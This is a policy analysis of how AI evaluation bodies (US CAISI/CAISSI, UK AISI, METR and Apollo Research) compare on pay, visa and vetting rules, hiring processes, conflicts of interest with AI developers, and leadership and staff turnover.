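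| CAISSI, agent security | $121,785–$197,200 | Unconfirmed | None, as a government body |
| UK AISI, below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 ($195,000) | The New York Times, May 2026 | None, as a government body |
| AI companies, offers that AISI staff gave up | "Multimillion-dollar" packages | The New York Times, May 2026 | Not broken down |

The CAISI range is unconfirmed, so applicants should check it with NIST. If it is correct, the two government institutes' ranges have almost the same maximum. METR's minimum is higher than Apollo's maximum.

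The last row comes from a New York Times description of offers that many AISI staff had turned down. People with offers that large are unlikely to be typical, so the row doesn't show what an in-house evaluator usually earns. Asking a company to separate salary from shares makes its offer easier to compare with METR's.

METR is willing to pay "very experienced and exceptional" researchers much more than the top of its salary range. Its range for cloud engineers starts at the same salary as its range for evaluation staff but ends about $75,000 lower. A founder who budgets for engineers as if they were cheaper support staff will therefore struggle to compete with METR for them.

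AISI's headline figure of £145,000 excludes pension contributions. According to AISI's *Careers*, technical pay consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", and the institute contributes 28.97% of the base salary to the employee's pension. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, the contribution would be about £42,000 a year. If the base were £60,000 and the allowance made up the rest, it would be about £17,400. Applicants therefore have reason to ask how AISI divides the sum. Even with the larger contribution, the total would be less than METR's minimum salary.

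Shares make a bigger difference than pensions, because nonprofit and government salaries cannot match what early Anthropic shareholders could gain. In a general recruitment advert first posted in January 2023, METR described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area, "excluding equity". The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4bn at the start of that year and reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900bn. That would be a 225-fold increase, although new share issues would have reduced the gain for each early shareholder.

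Apollo Research has become a company with investors, so it could now offer shares, but its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert mentions only a salary. Shares would help it recruit. They would also give evaluators a personal interest in sales of Watcher, Apollo's monitoring tool, and the buyer could be the developer whose model they were testing. Apollo could avoid this by paying evaluators higher salaries and reserving any shares for the product team.

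Evaluators can also compete for staff through the work they offer. AISI gives researchers access to unreleased models from several companies, whereas a researcher at a developer can usually study only that company's. It also offers plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. CAISI could make a similar offer, but the reported order in June to stop publishing its model assessments weakened it. Researchers who accept a lower salary often want their work to be public, partly because publications help them get their next job.

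### Citizenship, visas and vetting

| Employer | Who may take a technical post | Security vetting | Place of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US citizens | Depends on the post | In person, in Washington or San Francisco |
| UK AISI | People of almost any nationality, with visa sponsorship | Depends on the post | London or six other cities and towns, partly from home |
| METR | Foreigners too, probably with visa sponsorship | Not mentioned | Berkeley, three to five days a week |
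| Apollo | Foreigners too, with UK visa sponsorship | Not mentioned | London, in person |

NIST requires CAISI staff to be US citizens. For example, an Indian researcher with ten years at a San Francisco developer could not work at CAISI's office in that city, but METR could hire them across the bay. The rule is understandable for classified work, but it also applies to people who would only test published models, and many people with the right skills are foreign.

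CAISI's clearance rules vary more between posts. The cyber and biology posts required a current top-secret clearance, but the adverts for Agent Security and Frontier Assessment do not list one among the conditions of employment. Those two posts do require a drug test, and men born after 1959 must have registered for Selective Service, the list the government would use for a military draft. An American who has never worked for the government could therefore join either of these two teams more easily than the cyber team, but might not be allowed to see the classified evidence behind a colleague's choice of test.

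Britain's AISI has looser nationality rules for technical staff than for other staff. It can sponsor a visa for an engineer of almost any nationality, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status in Britain. A German policy adviser without settled status generally couldn't join.

Vetting can still limit what a foreign recruit does. Not every post at AISI requires it, but the two lower clearance levels usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest needs ten or more. If three members of a five-person cyber team moved to Britain last year, only the other two could normally get clearance to read intelligence about real attackers, and one of them might be on holiday when a new model arrives. A manager should record which tasks each newcomer can do and keep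 at least two cleared people on any team that depends on classified evidence.

METR is exempt from the annual lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, and attributes this to its nonprofit status. The exemption gives it an advantage over most American companies. METR expects to be able to sponsor most technical recruits who need a visa. It sees little chance of success for other roles and would try only for exceptional candidates. Apollo is now a company, so it should check whether its San Francisco office can get the same exemption.

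### What each selection process finds and misses

CAISI has used direct-hire authority, which lets federal agencies skip rating and ranking applicants when a job has a severe shortage of candidates. The hiring official receives every application that meets the minimum requirements, and military veterans get no preference. Applicants submit a résumé of at most two pages, and reviewers ignore anything beyond the second. For the two technical posts, unpaid experience counts towards the requirements but degrees don't, so a self-taught programmer with a year of suitable work could qualify when someone with a doctorate and no such experience would not.

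This process should quickly find people with an obvious record of relevant work, but it is less suited to judging that record. "Built evaluations for language models" could describe the person who designed a whole test or the one who formatted its questions. Someone who did excellent confidential work at a developer may have to leave out the best parts. The adverts don't describe a work test, so the choice depends heavily on how well the selecting official can question a candidate. An official without technical training should have an engineer or scientist in the interview.

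METR relies much more on seeing candidates work. Its general job advert from 2023 describes one to three work tests and one or two interviews, followed if possible by a trial of one to four weeks. The first test can take anywhere from under 45 minutes to three hours, and METR pays for any test expected to take more than an hour. The process for a particular job may now be different.

A trial can show how someone responds when an experiment fails, which an interview can't. It is also cheap compared with a bad hire. Four weeks at the bottom of METR's current pay range would cost about $22,000. But many good candidates can't leave a job for a month, and a developer is especially unlikely to let an employee spend that time at an organisation that evaluates its models. METR is willing to adapt the trial to each candidate, and a few paid days on a realistic task would probably reveal most of the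 same strengths and weaknesses.

For technical jobs, AISI asks for a CV and a short written statement, then sets one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Candidates also have two to four interviews, including a conversation with leadership. These steps give AISI several chances to notice a strong programmer who can't explain a result. But with up to six stages after the application, a candidate who has another offer may drop out.

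Apollo Research's hiring process consists of a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview with the chief executive. Apollo doesn't require a formal background and bases the technical interviews on the job rather than on standard programming puzzles. This should suit people who learned to test models outside a university or large company. But two and a half hours isn't long enough to show whether someone will keep investigating a strange result for a week. Having the chief executive interview every finalist is practical at 36 people but may become a bottleneck if Apollo grows as planned.

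Take-home tests have become harder to interpret now that an AI model can do much of the work. CAISI's job adverts include four written questions, which are optional and don't affect the score, and applicants must certify that they answered in their own words without AI. Apollo wants recruits who use language models fluently. It also uses AI to help screen applications, though a person reads every résumé. An evaluator should probably allow AI in the take-home test, as it will on the job, and then ask the candidate to defend the result in person. A candidate who can't explain why they excluded some runs from an analysis probably didn't make that decision.

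None of these published descriptions mentions a test of whether candidates will stand by an unwelcome result. An evaluator could add one in an hour. It could give the candidate a draft report with a conclusion the data don't fully support, and have an interviewer play a manager who wants to publish that day. A good candidate would correct the conclusion and explain what the data do support. A candidate who refuses to publish anything may also be difficult to employ, because every evaluation has some uncertainty.

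### Hiring people from the companies under evaluation

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's new director in April 2026. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. NDTV notes that the company was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

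A Commerce Department official gave a different account, saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). This doesn't contradict the reported reason, because the department didn't explain why it changed direction. It leaves some doubt about whether Burns had formally started.

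None of these accounts mentions Anthropic shares or any decision by Burns that favoured the company. The reported objection was to his previous employer, and the company's quarrel with the government may have made that matter more. A candidate's last employer is one of the easiest facts to check before making an offer. By checking afterwards, the administration lost a director and showed other researchers at AI companies that they might leave a well-paid job for a government post that lasts less than a week.

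That is a serious drawback because evaluators need people from AI companies. UK AISI, for example, employs former staff of OpenAI and Google. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which records should exist, which settings affect a test and which assurances don't mean much. Few people outside the developers have this experience.

A former employee may still own shares, hope to return or feel loyal to old colleagues, while one who left after a quarrel may be too eager to find fault. An evaluation organisation can manage these risks fairly easily for a researcher by keeping them off evaluations of the old employer for a year or two, but it is much harder for a director. A CAISI director who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would miss a large part of the centre's work, and a deputy would have to make those decisions. So caution about Burns was reasonable, but it only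 justified settling the terms before appointing him.

Fall came from government science, which avoided the problem of ties to a developer. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, served as acting head of its advanced research agency and worked at the Office of Naval Research. A director with this background needs senior colleagues who know how the companies work, and their appointments will raise the same questions about loyalty.

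In Britain's best-known conflict-of-interest case, Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining the institute. He told The New York Times that the decision was "expensive" but right. The sale ended his financial interest in the company but couldn't remove any personal connections.

Apollo has the clearest published rule on staff who own shares in AI developers. It doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a developer evaluate that developer. METR's rule against donations from employees of frontier developers doesn't cover shares its own staff own. AISI's careers page covers nationality and vetting, but not shares or former employers. A candidate for AISI or METR should ask whether they would have to sell any shares in AI developers or only declare them.

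CAISI relies on financial disclosures, which recruits in Frontier Assessment and Agent Security and its partnerships manager all had to file within 30 days of starting. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, so a new employee could work on an entire assessment before the form was due. An evaluation organisation should ask recruits about their shares before their first day and keep anyone who hasn't answered off the affected evaluation.

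Requiring recruits to sell their shares isn't always practical, because employees of a private company often can't sell whenever they like and might have to wait months for an opportunity. Until then, the evaluator can assign them to other companies' models, but this becomes difficult if too many recruits come from the same developer. If four people on a technical team of ten came from one developer, only six could work on that developer's models, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI alone needs six. Managers planning a hiring round should therefore consider how many candidates come from each developer, as well as their skills.

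### Leaders and staff who leave

Fall's appointment lasted about three months. The Commerce Department introduced him in April 2026 as the centre's "next Director" and confirmed his resignation on 20 July. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason for his departure.

Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director three weeks after becoming director of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one. An acting director can keep evaluations running, but it is harder for them to make decisions that last for years, such as opening a new research area or promising a scientist a long project, because the next director may reverse them.

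NIST cut probationary staff in 2025, which gave junior staff reason to worry. Probationary employees have usually joined or changed posts recently, and they have less job protection than their colleagues. That makes them easy to cut, but cutting them can remove the newest skills, which matter a great deal because AI testing methods change every few months.

According to CAISI's technical job adverts, recruits may also have to serve a one-year trial. They lose their jobs at the end of it unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs as well as the person's performance. A good employee could therefore lose their job because a manager had resigned or the paperwork was late. A team leader should start collecting evidence for each recruit after about nine months and find out who will sign the certification.

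Those who pass the trial may not have a permanent job either. According to the adverts, CAISI can extend an appointment up to four years without another competition. That may suit someone who wants to spend a few years in government, as some of AISI's staff do on what they call a "tour of duty". But a team of 40 would have to replace ten people a year if everyone stayed four years. If everyone stayed two, it would have to replace twenty a year, and experienced staff would spend much of their time training newcomers.

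None of CAISSI's six teams was hiring when NIST last updated the centre's careers page on 30 September 2026, one day after the executive order that led to the centre's new name. NIST doesn't say why, but the reorganisation, the $10m budget or both could explain it. A short pause does little harm, but a team that loses its only biologist during a long one can't run biological evaluations properly until hiring resumes.

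The one route still open is a National Academies fellowship programme, through which the Applied Systems team accepts researchers. It has application rounds only in February and August, so it can't fill an urgent gap, and the other five teams don't advertise it. Ordinary hiring will also take time to recover. Apollo aims for recruits to start two to three months after their first interview. At that pace, a team that reopened applications in January would probably wait until spring for its first recruit, or longer if the post required a clearance.

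AISI may have had a gap in hiring too. According to its undated careers page, no technical roles are open, but the page lists a workplace technology engineer just below. AISI's advert for the Misuse Red Team closed on 30 September, so this may only be a pause between hiring rounds. A hiring gap does less damage at an institute of AISI's size than at CAISSI.

Leaders have also left the British institute. AISI's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but gives no dates or reasons for the changes. The director's post has changed hands too, and Adam Beaumont held it on an interim basis in mid-2026. No dismissal like Burns's has been reported at AISI.

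Independent evaluators have lost people too. METR's website lists Michael Chen as no longer affiliated. An old Apollo advert lists Mikita Balesni on its evaluation team. He later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed him in October 2026 in the dispute over contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI also lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, and David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports. Moves between companies and evaluators suggest that they compete for some of the same people.

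These cases don't provide a turnover rate. An outsider can estimate one by counting how many people on an old team list are still there a year later. Apollo's advert named eleven people on the evaluation team. At least two of them, Jérémy Scheurer and Rusheb Shah, were still at Apollo in July 2026, while Balesni had left before October. Checking the other eight against a saved copy of the July list would take a few minutes. The count wouldn't separate people who resigned from people whose contracts ended, so someone judging an evaluator should also ask how many technical staff left by choice in the past year and what work stopped as a result.

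When someone leaves an evaluator for a developer, the evaluator loses a staff member, but the developer gains someone who knows how to test its models. That person also knows the evaluator's secret tasks and how it scores them. The evaluator can require people who leave to keep this confidential, but it has no reliable way to check whether they do, so it should also replace the most important tasks before it next tests the new employer's models.
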